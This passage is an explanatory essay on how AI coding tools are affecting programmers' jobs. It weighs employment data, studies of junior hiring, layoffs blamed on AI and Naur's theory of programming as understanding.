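| Typical hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07, then $18.17 | $14.30, then $12.43 |

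When automation removes the easy tasks from a job, the remaining workers must be able to do the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. When it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls. Autor and Thompson found this pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the words in its description were. They also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, whether those tasks were easy or hard.

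If deciding what software should do is the hard part of programming, AI that writes the code should make programmers more like accounting clerks, with fewer jobs and higher pay. If agents take over design and debugging as well, and people only describe what they want and try the result, programmers could become more like inventory clerks. Many more people could then do the work, for lower pay.

The same task can also be hard in one job and easy in another. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that basic coding may be routine for a senior engineer but a specialised skill for a junior one. AI that does basic coding should therefore raise the value of senior engineers and lower the value of what juniors know. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, find that firms adopting GitHub Copilot did shift their hiring towards experienced staff.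 But these firms hired fewer juniors for coding jobs, whereas the history of inventory clerks would suggest that they would hire more juniors at lower pay.

Autor and Thompson's theory still depends on demand, because their model assumes an elasticity above 1. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could instead have fallen because firms already had all the accounting they wanted.

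### If software needs no human labour

All of these arguments assume that each piece of software still takes some human work. Bessen acknowledged in 2018 that if machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer matters to employment. He thought this was rare, because of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely due to automation. He expected AI to automate only some tasks in most jobs for the next 10 or 20 years, because it failed "miserably" at many of the others. AI now fails that badly at far fewer programming tasks.

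Employment could start falling while programs still need some human labour. Suppose a program takes $100 of programmers' time and $5 of computing, the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, and the price equals the cost. As the labour needed falls from $100 to $10, the price drops from $105 to $15, people buy far more programs, and the number of programmers rises by 85%. When the labour falls from $10 to $1, the price drops only to $6, because the computing still costs $5, and there are now 27% fewer programmers than at the start. When the last $1 of labour goes, there are no programmers left, although people are buying more software than ever.

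The last stage of automation could also come quickly. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that a firm gains little by automating one of a worker's 20 tasks if it must still employ the worker for the other 19. Automating the last task saves the whole salary, so firms have the strongest reason to invest when a job is almost fully automated. A commenter on the essay applied this to office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". In that case, a growing number of well-paid programmers would be poor evidence that the profession is safe.

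## What has happened to programmers' jobs since 2022?

The United States has more software developers but fewer computer programmers than before ChatGPT came out. Employers advertise far fewer software jobs than in 2022, though somewhat more than in early 2025. Overall growth in coding jobs has slowed, and it is hard to say how much of that is due to AI.

### Jobs, unemployment and pay

The newest detailed job count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), is for May 2025. That count and the pay figures below come from employers, and the unemployment rates come from a survey of households.

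| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, May 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Unemployment rate, 2025 | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The number of programmers fell by 16%, or about 18,000, in the year after May 2024, when there were 109,870, according to *Computer Programmers salary*, an unofficial copy of the Bureau's figures. The number of developers rose by 1.4%, or 24,000, to 1,717,800 in the slightly broader count behind the official projections. Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers also made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021.

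The employer survey's estimates are slow to show sudden changes because each one combines three years of responses. The oldest responses behind the May 2025 figures date from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Unemployment among programmers and developers was below the 4.3% rate for all workers in 2025, but some related occupations had much higher rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the rate at 10.6% for web developers, 7.8% for web and digital interface designers and 7.1% for software testers. Each of these groups has fewer than 80,000 people, so the rates are unreliable. All five occupations together had a rate of about 3.5%. These occupational rates also exclude people who left computing for other work and graduates who never found a first job.

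Developers' pay has held up. Lemire finds that their average salary is about $148,000, slightly higher than in 2021. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, finds that advertised pay for software jobs rose 2.1% in the year to December 2025, slightly less than inflation.

Programmers' median pay rose by 16.0% between May 2019 and May 2025, while the median occupation's pay rose by 24.5%, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes the Bureau's figures. Consumer prices went up by about a quarter over the same period, so the typical programmer could buy less in 2025 than in 2019. The household survey shows faster growth, with programmers' median weekly pay rising from $1,772 in 2022 to $2,043 in 2025, according to FRED. But most of that rise came in 2025, after a fall in 2024, which looks more like sampling noise than a sudden raise.

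### The quarter of programming jobs that vanished

Yearly averages from FRED show that the number of programmers employed full-time fell 23%, from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, roughly in line with the 27.5% fall that the press reported in early 2025. The number then rose to 352,000 in 2025.

The fall looks so large partly because programmer employment was unusually high in 2022. The 2025 figure is 17% below 2022 but only 9% below 2021, when there were 387,000 full-time programmers. Only about one worker in 350 is a programmer, so the household survey reaches few programmers and its figures fluctuate. Between 2024 and 2025 it shows an 8% rise, while the employer survey shows a 16% fall.

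Programming jobs also fell this steeply long before AI could write code. After the dot-com crash, the number of full-time programmers fell by 29% in three years, to 492,000 in 2003.

Some of the missing programmers may have become developers, whether or not their work changed. Census figures in Data USA's *Software developers* show about 870,000 more developers in 2024 than in 2018, and the site's matching page for programmers shows about 130,000 fewer. The site presents both changes as yearly growth rates, but they are totals for six years.

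### Job advertisements

The number of job advertisements for programmers has risen and fallen much more than the number of jobs. In 2022 Indeed carried more than twice as many advertisements for software developers as just before the pandemic, a bigger increase than in any other field, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). By February 2025 it carried about 35% fewer than before the pandemic, and more than two-thirds fewer than at the peak. Advertisements for all jobs were still 10% above their pre-pandemic level.

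Advertisements for software jobs then began to recover. In July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab reported that they had risen almost 15% since February 24, 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen 7%. Software job advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

Claude Code launched when software job postings were near their low point, so measuring from its launch makes the recovery look larger. On February 7, 2025, the index in FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* was 66, where 100 is the level of February 2020. From then to mid-2026, it rose about 10%.

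Between May 2022 and May 2026, job advertisements fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last of those years the same occupations generally recovered most. Indeed Hiring Lab does not credit AI with the recovery, though it notes that 37% of the increase in software advertisements came from jobs with AI in the title. Most of the increase was in senior roles. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software advertisements in April 2026 mentioned AI.

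A firm can grow while advertising fewer jobs if fewer of its staff leave. During the 2022 boom, many people moved between employers, which showed up in job advertisements but not in employment figures.

### Crane and Soto's estimate

Counts like these can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes after 2022. Crane and Soto tried to do so for the group they call coders, which they chose because it should feel the effects of AI first. In Anthropic's data from early 2025, computer and mathematical occupations made up 3.4% of the workforce but accounted for more than a third of requests to Claude, and almost all of those requests concerned programming.

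Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, coder employment had been growing by about 4.9% a year, against 1.3% for private employment as a whole. Afterwards it grew by about 1% a year, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from 6.1% to roughly zero.

The industries that employ coders could simply have had a bad few years. Crane and Soto therefore built a comparison series, which estimates how coder employment would have grown if coders had remained a fixed share of every industry's workforce:

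comparison growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is the share of all coders who worked in an industry the month before, and g is the growth of the other jobs in that industry. g excludes coders' jobs because cuts to them would lower the benchmark.

Suppose 60% of coders work for software contractors and 40% for banks. In a year, the contractors' other jobs grow by 5% and the banks' other jobs shrink by 2.5%. The comparison series then grows by 0.6 × 5% − 0.4 × 2.5% = 2%. If the number of coders falls by 1%, the gap of 3 percentage points is specific to coders.

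Coder employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the comparison series before ChatGPT, and about 4.2 points more slowly afterwards. The main result is the 3.2-point difference, which means that industry conditions explain only 0.7 points of the original 3.9-point slowdown. In the industries with the most coders, however, they explain over 40% of the slowdown.

The estimated slowdown is still 3.0 points if the Covid period is left out, and 4.4 points if 2022 and 2023 are left out. Occupations with little exposure to AI had no comparable slowdown in the main version of the test. Crane and Soto found that the trend in coders' wages did not change around 2022, so the effect seems to have been on how many coders firms employ.

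The definition of a coder is a weaker point. The cut-off of 2.76 on the programming scale narrowly includes computer scientists and web developers, who score 2.78 and make up a third of the group, and narrowly excludes IT managers, who score 2.75. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The direction of the result therefore looks more reliable than its size.

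The timing also doesn't clearly point to AI. The gap between coder employment and the comparison series didn't widen substantially until mid-2024. Crane and Soto find this delay plausible because firms needed time to see the models improve. But a formal test dates the change in trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the end of the Covid period from the effect of ChatGPT, but they admit that their samples are too noisy to settle the question.

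### The 500,000 missing jobs

The figure of 500,000 comes from the paper itself. Crane and Soto take 5.735 million coder jobs in November 2022 and shrink the number by 3% a year for three years:

5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000

This is a rough estimate of the jobs that would have existed without large-scale use of language models. The statistical uncertainty in the 3.2-point estimate alone allows a range of about 330,000 to 740,000 jobs.

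The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* quotes the figure correctly and repeats the warning against treating it as a count of lost jobs. But it also describes programmer employment as "still falling" by three points a year, when employment was growing by about 1%. The headline understates the slowdown, since growth fell from 4.9% to 1%, a drop of much more than half.

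Crane and Soto give two main reasons for not describing these as lost jobs. Many people who would have become coders found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now use coding skills. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity creates elsewhere in the economy.

Their history of bank tellers shows how the method can make a change look worse than it was. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work, and the method correctly shows a large shock to the occupation. Yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from 1980, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. If AI is helping software firms grow and hire more staff in other jobs, the comparison series will rise and coders will seem to fall further behind, even if none of them has lost a job.

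Firms may also have slowed hiring before AI saved them any work, because they expect it to replace coders. Hiring could recover if AI saves less work than they expect.

### Interest rates, overhiring, taxes and offshoring

The comparison series controls for anything that makes all jobs in an industry grow or shrink by the same proportion, but not for anything that hurts coders more than their colleagues, whether that is AI or something else.

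Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. If a software company responds by cutting every department by a tenth, coders remain the same share of its staff and the method correctly excludes the cut. But if the company instead keeps its sales team and cancels the new product its coders were building, the method wrongly counts the effect of higher interest rates as a shock to coders.

Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, blames weak technology hiring partly on overstaffing after the pandemic, according to CIO Dive. Jobs at software publishers grew by 10.4% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then hardly at all. By July 2025 employment in the industries with many coders was about where their growth before Covid would have predicted, which fits a return to normal. The method accounts for firms that hired too many people of every kind, but not for firms that hired too many coders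 in particular. There was probably not much excess of coders to undo, though, because coder employment had only just returned to its pre-Covid trend by late 2022.

The tax explanation concerns a 2017 US law. Starting in 2022, it required companies to deduct research costs, which usually include developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Suppose a startup earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it would have no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, because the five years started at the midpoint of the tax year. It would owe tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate.

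The tax change made developers more expensive without affecting the cost of sales staff, so the comparison with sales staff can't rule it out as a cause. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the change reduced research spending and another, covering more firms, that found no cut in firms' own research. Their best evidence against the tax explanation is that the slowdown was nearly as large in industries with few coders, where the tax should matter less, as in those with many (3.0 points compared with 3.6). Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, which may have helped the recovery in job advertisements that had started a few months earlier.

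Offshoring is the explanation the method is least able to rule out. Crane and Soto give the example of data entry, much of which American firms moved abroad while keeping their other staff at home. The method shows this as a shock specific to data entry clerks. A firm that opened an engineering office in Bangalore and stopped hiring coders in Texas would produce the same pattern. Crane and Soto leave open whether coders who work remotely or abroad are more vulnerable to AI, and their data can't show how many US jobs have moved.

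AI still explains the slowdown better than any one of these other explanations, because only AI should hurt coders in nearly all industries and keep hurting them more after 2023. But several causes could each account for part of the 3 points, and nobody has worked out the shares.

### Evidence from other countries

Other countries are a useful check because a US tax rule can't explain what happens there. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had almost no effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. However, the records ended in 2024, when the American gap had only begun to widen and few people used coding agents.

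Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all job advertisements had risen since early 2025 in most of the large economies it studied, but not in Germany or France. 中财网's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same analysis, lists Britain, Canada and Australia among the countries with a rise. The American tax change of July 2025 is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the recovery. But a share can rise because other advertisements have fallen, so these figures don't show that British employers are looking for more developers than before.

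Indian IT services companies do much of the world's contract programming. In July 2025 the largest of them, Tata Consultancy Services, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI was the reason. The cuts are weak evidence against the idea that American firms are simply sending coding jobs to India, since they come from only one company.

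### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies have blamed AI for some of their own cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of these claims are AI washing, which means attributing to AI job cuts that were made for other reasons. They examine three cases from 2026:

- **Block**, a payments company, announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made it possible to work with "smaller and flatter teams". But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there who turned down a 75% raise and quit, reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
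- **Snap**, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive mainly cited AI and said it was generating 65% of new code. An activist investor had been demanding cuts, and 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts due to AI should fall on programmers throughout the company.
- **Intuit**, which makes accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May and announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. The press connected the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

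Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same pattern in every such story they examined. The Snap and Intuit cases are convincing. Block is less clear, since a company can be overstaffed and also need fewer people because of AI. Nearly every firm that lays people off has a financial motive, so finding one doesn't show that AI played no part.

Their survey evidence is stronger. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than money trouble. In another, of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. The second survey doesn't quite support the idea that AI has nothing to do with layoffs, since people who lose their jobs because executives expect too much of AI still lose them because of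 AI, though their firms may have to hire again.

Since March 2025, New York State has included a box about AI on the form that employers must file before a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, the coffee company Nespresso. Its layoffs covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 affected workers, or about 0.2%.

Yet Computerworld's *Tech sector continues downward slide amid modest US job growth in November* (2025) reports that the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas attributed 31,039 job cuts to AI in a count from late 2025, second only to the 50,437 attributed to cost-cutting. This count is based on the reasons employers give in public, and it is probably too high because employers may benefit from mentioning AI to investors. The count based on state forms is probably too low, since employers gain nothing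 from admitting there that AI was a reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on June 11, 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so their cases don't cover how firms have used that model or later ones. If firms had since begun replacing coders on a large scale, the effect should appear first in computer systems design, the industry that employs the most coders. FRED's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* shows 2.36 million jobs there in June and 2.37 million in October. Employment fell by about 39,000 in September but recovered the next month. The October figure is roughly 1.5% lower than a year earlier, though only the year-earlier figure is seasonally adjusted. Employment is declining slowly, with no sign yet of mass layoffs.

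Jobs in the information sector fell faster, by 3.3% in the year to July 2026, according to Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary*. People often treat that sector as a stand-in for technology, but it includes newspapers and leaves out computer systems design.

The slowdown that Crane and Soto found could have happened with few layoffs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 coders, and 100 of them quit or retire each year. To grow by 4%, it has to hire 140 people. If it hires 110 instead, it grows by 1%, which is 3 points less, and nobody is laid off. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research showing that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring. They could therefore be right about layoffs even if AI is slowing job growth, which in this example would affect the 30 people the firm would otherwise have hired.

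## Are beginners being shut out of the profession?

When firms hire fewer people instead of laying people off, this mostly hurts people who don't have a job yet. Beginners are a small part of the workforce, so total employment can grow while it becomes much harder to start a career.

Laurie Voss's *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (July 2026) found that the number of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 19% from its peak in late 2022. Every age group over 30 had grown, and the number aged 41 to 49 was up 14%. The decline is easy to miss in the total, which rose by 4.4%, because the youngest group makes up only about 8% of developers and its losses took only about 1.5% off the total. Voss notes that age is a rough substitute for experience, since a person who changes career at 35 is a beginner too.

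### The payroll records

Voss measured those figures from a chart in an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of AI and young workers. The Stanford researchers use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their August 2026 update follows the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026.

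They sort all occupations, not just computing ones, into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 they had in 2022). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

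Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, so the gap comes from reduced hiring. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations. The tax change or the overhiring of coders is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though either could have made things worse for young programmers.

### Firms that adopted AI

Payroll records don't show which employers use AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

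Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9% behind over six quarters. Senior employment did not fall behind in this way. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm at the same time gave about the same result, which rules out causes that affect both equally, such as a bad year for sales.

The drop in junior hiring began within months of ChatGPT's release, before AI could have taken over much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. Firms that chose to adopt AI may also differ from the rest in other ways that affect junior hiring.

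### The Copilot contract reviews

In Raymond and Dillon's sample, firms that later bought GitHub Copilot had increased their software engineering staff by 15.6% between 2021 and 2022, against 10.3% at firms that didn't buy it. Because growing firms were more likely to buy Copilot, a simple comparison makes it look good for jobs, with software engineering employment rising 1.8% after adoption. Raymond and Dillon found a way around this problem.

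The researchers needed a reason for some firms to adopt earlier that had nothing to do with their hiring plans, and they found one in GitHub's sales calendar. Many large companies manage their code with GitHub Enterprise and review the contract about once a year. These companies had set their review dates before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. GitHub's salespeople offered Copilot at these reviews, so a firm with a February review got the offer months before a similar firm with a November review.

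Across 5,425 firms, a review raised the chance of having Copilot 12 months later by 19.3 percentage points. It also lowered technical hiring by 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%. As in Cui and colleagues' trials, the researchers attribute the whole difference to the firms that adopted because of the nudge:

−0.087 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.45, and e^(−0.45) ≈ 0.64

Hiring at those firms was therefore about 36% lower than it would have been. The same method gives a 45% drop in junior software engineering hires. That figure comes from the gap between junior and senior hiring, so it seems to be a drop relative to senior hiring. Departures did not detectably rise.

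Hiring did not measurably change for systems and infrastructure staff, who write less code, or for accountants and financial analysts. This supports the idea that Copilot was the cause, because budget cuts that tended to come with contract reviews would probably have reduced hiring for those jobs too.

The estimates apply only to firms that bought Copilot because of a review, roughly a fifth of the sample. Firms that would have bought it anyway, or that turned it down, may have responded differently. The sample also leaves out small companies, and its average firm has 8,292 workers. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when Copilot suggested code and answered questions but could not yet do whole jobs. Some of the people these firms didn't hire will have found work elsewhere, so junior jobs across the economy may have fallen by much less than 45%.

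The size of the effect is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of 3% to 65% for technical hiring and 1% to 85% for junior software hiring. The average firm hired about 2.5% of its workforce each month, or 30 people a year for every 100 it employed. A 36% cut in hiring for a whole year would leave it with about 11 fewer people per 100, yet Raymond and Dillon detected no change in technical headcount after 12 months. The cut may have built up gradually, or the true effect may be near the lower end of the range.

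### Did the decline start too early?

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that interest rates are a better explanation than AI. Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the drop that the payroll study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI first released a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies.

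They also describe how the statistics can mislead. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay about the same size, because people move in from below as others move out. A hiring freeze that had nothing to do with age would therefore look as if it had been aimed at the young.

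This explains well why any slowdown hits the youngest group hardest, but not why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations for so long. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the payroll researchers replied that interest rates don't account for the disproportionate drop in entry-level hiring. Their August update supports this. The gap kept widening while rates levelled off and then fell, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the estimate.

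AI probably had little to do with the first part of the decline, but it is a much more likely cause of the later part. Young developers' employment fell fastest in 2024 and early 2025, which Voss points out is when coding tools began to finish whole tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their evidence.

 

The first is education. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for that halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else was hurting graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is best at what people learn at university. The second is that the gap is far smaller in the government's American Community Survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, and possibly zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data. ADP's clients tend to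 be larger firms, so the payroll data could miss young people who found work at small ones.

Studies of job advertisements also disagree, even when they use the same database, from the company Lightcast. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had moved broadly in parallel. Westby, Modestino and Cheng's *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (2026) looked only at software developers and found that junior advertisements fell 14% to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, with no such drop in mechanical engineering.

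The two studies define "junior" differently. The New York Fed used Lightcast's own labels, which rely on job titles and descriptions. Westby and colleagues counted any job asking for three years' experience or less, and found that employers had mostly raised the experience they wanted within the same job titles. If a firm starts asking for four years instead of two, a new graduate can no longer get that job. The change counts as a lost junior job under the second definition but may not under the first.

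The Danish evidence, which ends in 2024, favours the sceptics. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell there too, but that AI use did not explain the fall.

### Why beginners' work went first

Suppose the library's software supplier hires a graduate. In the past, a senior programmer might have spent an hour explaining the overdue-reminder program, given the graduate a week to write it, and spent two hours reviewing the result. The task suited a beginner because it was small, the instructions were clear, and mistakes were easy to spot. Such tasks also suit an agent, so the senior programmer can now give it the same explanation and review the code that afternoon, without needing the graduate.

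Job advertisements show signs of this change. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that had adopted AI were dropping the tasks it can do from junior advertisements, but were not replacing them with senior tasks. Westby and colleagues found more demand for problem solving, communication and attention to detail in the junior software jobs that remained, but no general shift towards specialist AI skills.

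This also helps explain why Cui and colleagues found that Copilot helped newer developers most, while other researchers find that firms hire fewer of them. If each junior gets through the simple work faster, a firm with a fixed amount of it needs fewer juniors. Lerner, who teaches Python for a living, describes the employer's reasoning in *Do programmers have a future?* (2026): if using AI well takes experience, a few senior developers with a large token budget look like a better buy than a group of beginners.

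### Who trains the next seniors?

Most senior programmers learned on the job as beginners. A firm pays to train beginners, but they can then leave.

Suppose training a beginner costs a firm $50,000 over two years, after subtracting the value of their work. A trained programmer then earns the firm $100,000 more than their salary over the next few years. If everyone stays, the firm gains $50,000 per beginner. If half leave for competitors as soon as they are trained, the firm only breaks even, although the industry still gains $50,000 per beginner. Now suppose agents make beginners' simple work almost worthless, so the net cost of training rises to $80,000. If half still leave, the firm loses $30,000 per beginner and stops hiring them, even though the industry would still gain $20,000 for each one trained.

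Beginners could in principle cover the difference by accepting lower pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between young workers' starting pay and AI exposure.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because nobody would have learned anything ten years later. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, built a mathematical model of the problem. Each year some seniors leave and some juniors learn enough to replace them:

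seniors next year = (1 − a) × seniors + (1 − b) × q × juniors

The number of seniors stays steady when as many juniors become seniors as seniors leave. This happens when there are a / ((1 − b) × q) juniors for each senior, where a and b are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave, and q is the share of the remaining juniors who become skilled enough to be seniors. Because productivity does not appear in that ratio, AI that makes everyone more productive leaves the long-run balance between juniors and seniors unchanged. AI that helps juniors learn faster raises q, which permanently lowers the number of juniors per senior.

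The path to that balance can be rough. Suppose a, b and q are all 20%, a senior does twice as much work as a junior, and the total amount of work is fixed. A firm with 100 seniors then needs 125 juniors. If AI makes everyone 50% more productive overnight, the model gives these numbers:

| | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 125 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 17 |
| Year 2 | 83 | 51 |
| Year 3 | 74 | 68 |
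| Year 4 | 70 | 76 |
| Long run | 67 | 83 |

In the first year, the seniors can do nearly all the work, so junior jobs almost disappear. As seniors leave, the firm needs juniors again. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter the job market during this drop in hiring a "lost cohort", and find that a large enough shock can make firms swing between having too few juniors and too many.

The recovery in the table depends on AI improving only once. If productivity jumps again every year or two, junior jobs may never recover between jumps. The table also assumes that people will still do senior work. If agents learn to do that work too before the shortage arrives, firms that stopped training will have lost little. Firms that hire no juniors now are in effect betting that agents will.

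### How students and employers have responded

Recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering have an unemployment rate of about 7.1%, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). That is about twice the 2025 rate for software developers of all ages. Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job. Unemployment among computing graduates is high partly because the large classes that enrolled during the coding boom are now looking for work at the same time.

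Students are turning away from computing. In autumn 2025, computing enrolment at four-year universities fell 8.1%, the steepest drop in any field, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects the figures, reports that graduate computing enrolment fell 14.0% while total US enrolment rose 1.0%. By spring 2026, undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

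The falls are larger on some campuses. At the University of Tennessee, computer science enrolment more than doubled from 291 to 672 between 2015 and 2024, then dropped 17% in a year, according to MarketWatch (2026). Stanford awarded almost 14% fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, according to Bensen's *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (2026). However, ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes growing demand for a little computer science alongside another degree.

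Large employers have gone in opposite directions. Voss reports that IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring, on the theory that juniors with AI can do work that once needed a senior. IBM has redesigned the junior job around talking to customers and writing specifications. Salesforce hired no engineers in its last fiscal year. Firms in the New York Fed's region more often report retraining staff in jobs exposed to AI than cutting hiring, but retraining helps people who already have a job, not beginners looking for one.

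Smaller firms may offer beginners another way in. Hollingsworth and Forster describe Jack Zemke, who sent out hundreds of applications before graduating from Tulane University and got almost no replies. A civil engineering firm then hired him to promote AI among its staff, and a year later he moved to an AI startup. Lerner expects many more jobs like this, because he thinks every organisation will want custom software and at least a part-time programmer to direct the agents that write it. But a beginner who is a firm's only programmer has nobody senior to learn from.

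Voss suggested watching whether young developers' employment rose in the next payroll update. The August update doesn't report a rise, and the gap had widened across exposed occupations. Fewer graduates will eventually mean less competition for each junior job, but graduate numbers will fall at different times at different colleges. At Carleton College in Minnesota, MarketWatch found 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below.

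## What is lost if people stop writing programs themselves?

People have usually become programmers by writing programs, first as students and then in junior jobs. If agents write the programs instead, people may lose things that employment figures don't measure. Hayes thought there would be a loss even if machines became better programmers than people. Welsh had said that "Writing code sucks anyway!", and Hayes replied that for him it had long been "a source of pleasure and enlightenment".

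That reply claims that writing a program is a way of understanding something and that it is enjoyable. Others add that anyone who directs programs needs to be able to write them. Employers have little reason to pay for a programmer's enjoyment but will pay for skill that keeps their software working. A school may care about understanding even if none of its pupils ever works as a programmer.

### Naur's theory of programming

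The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the best-known argument that programming is a form of understanding. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, meaning their knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code is secondary. He borrowed the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

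Suppose a library's reminder program waits until three days after the due date to send notices, because the programmer who wrote it knows that books returned to another branch can take three days to appear in the catalogue. Years later, the librarians ask a newcomer to make the program send reminders sooner, and the newcomer deletes the delay. The program passes its tests, but members start getting notices for books they have already returned.

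A comment in the code would have prevented this mistake, but Naur thought no amount of documentation could prevent every such mistake. His main evidence was a compiler that one group had written and another was extending. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group. It still proposed several patches that would have destroyed the compiler's "power and simplicity", even though the documents described a better way. The first group spotted the problem instantly each time. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice, and after about ten years "amorphous additions" had made its original structure useless.

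Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running, and nobody notices the death until someone asks for a change. He thought rebuilding a theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and that a new team would usually do better to throw the code away and start again. Two cases, a compiler and an industrial monitoring system, are thin evidence for this, but many programmers who have inherited old code will recognise the description.

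### When nobody held the theory

By Naur's definition, a program that agents write and nobody reads is dead from the start. This may partly explain why maintainers rejected so many AI changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Naur pointed out that many changes can produce the same behaviour, and only someone who holds the program's theory can tell which ones suit its design.

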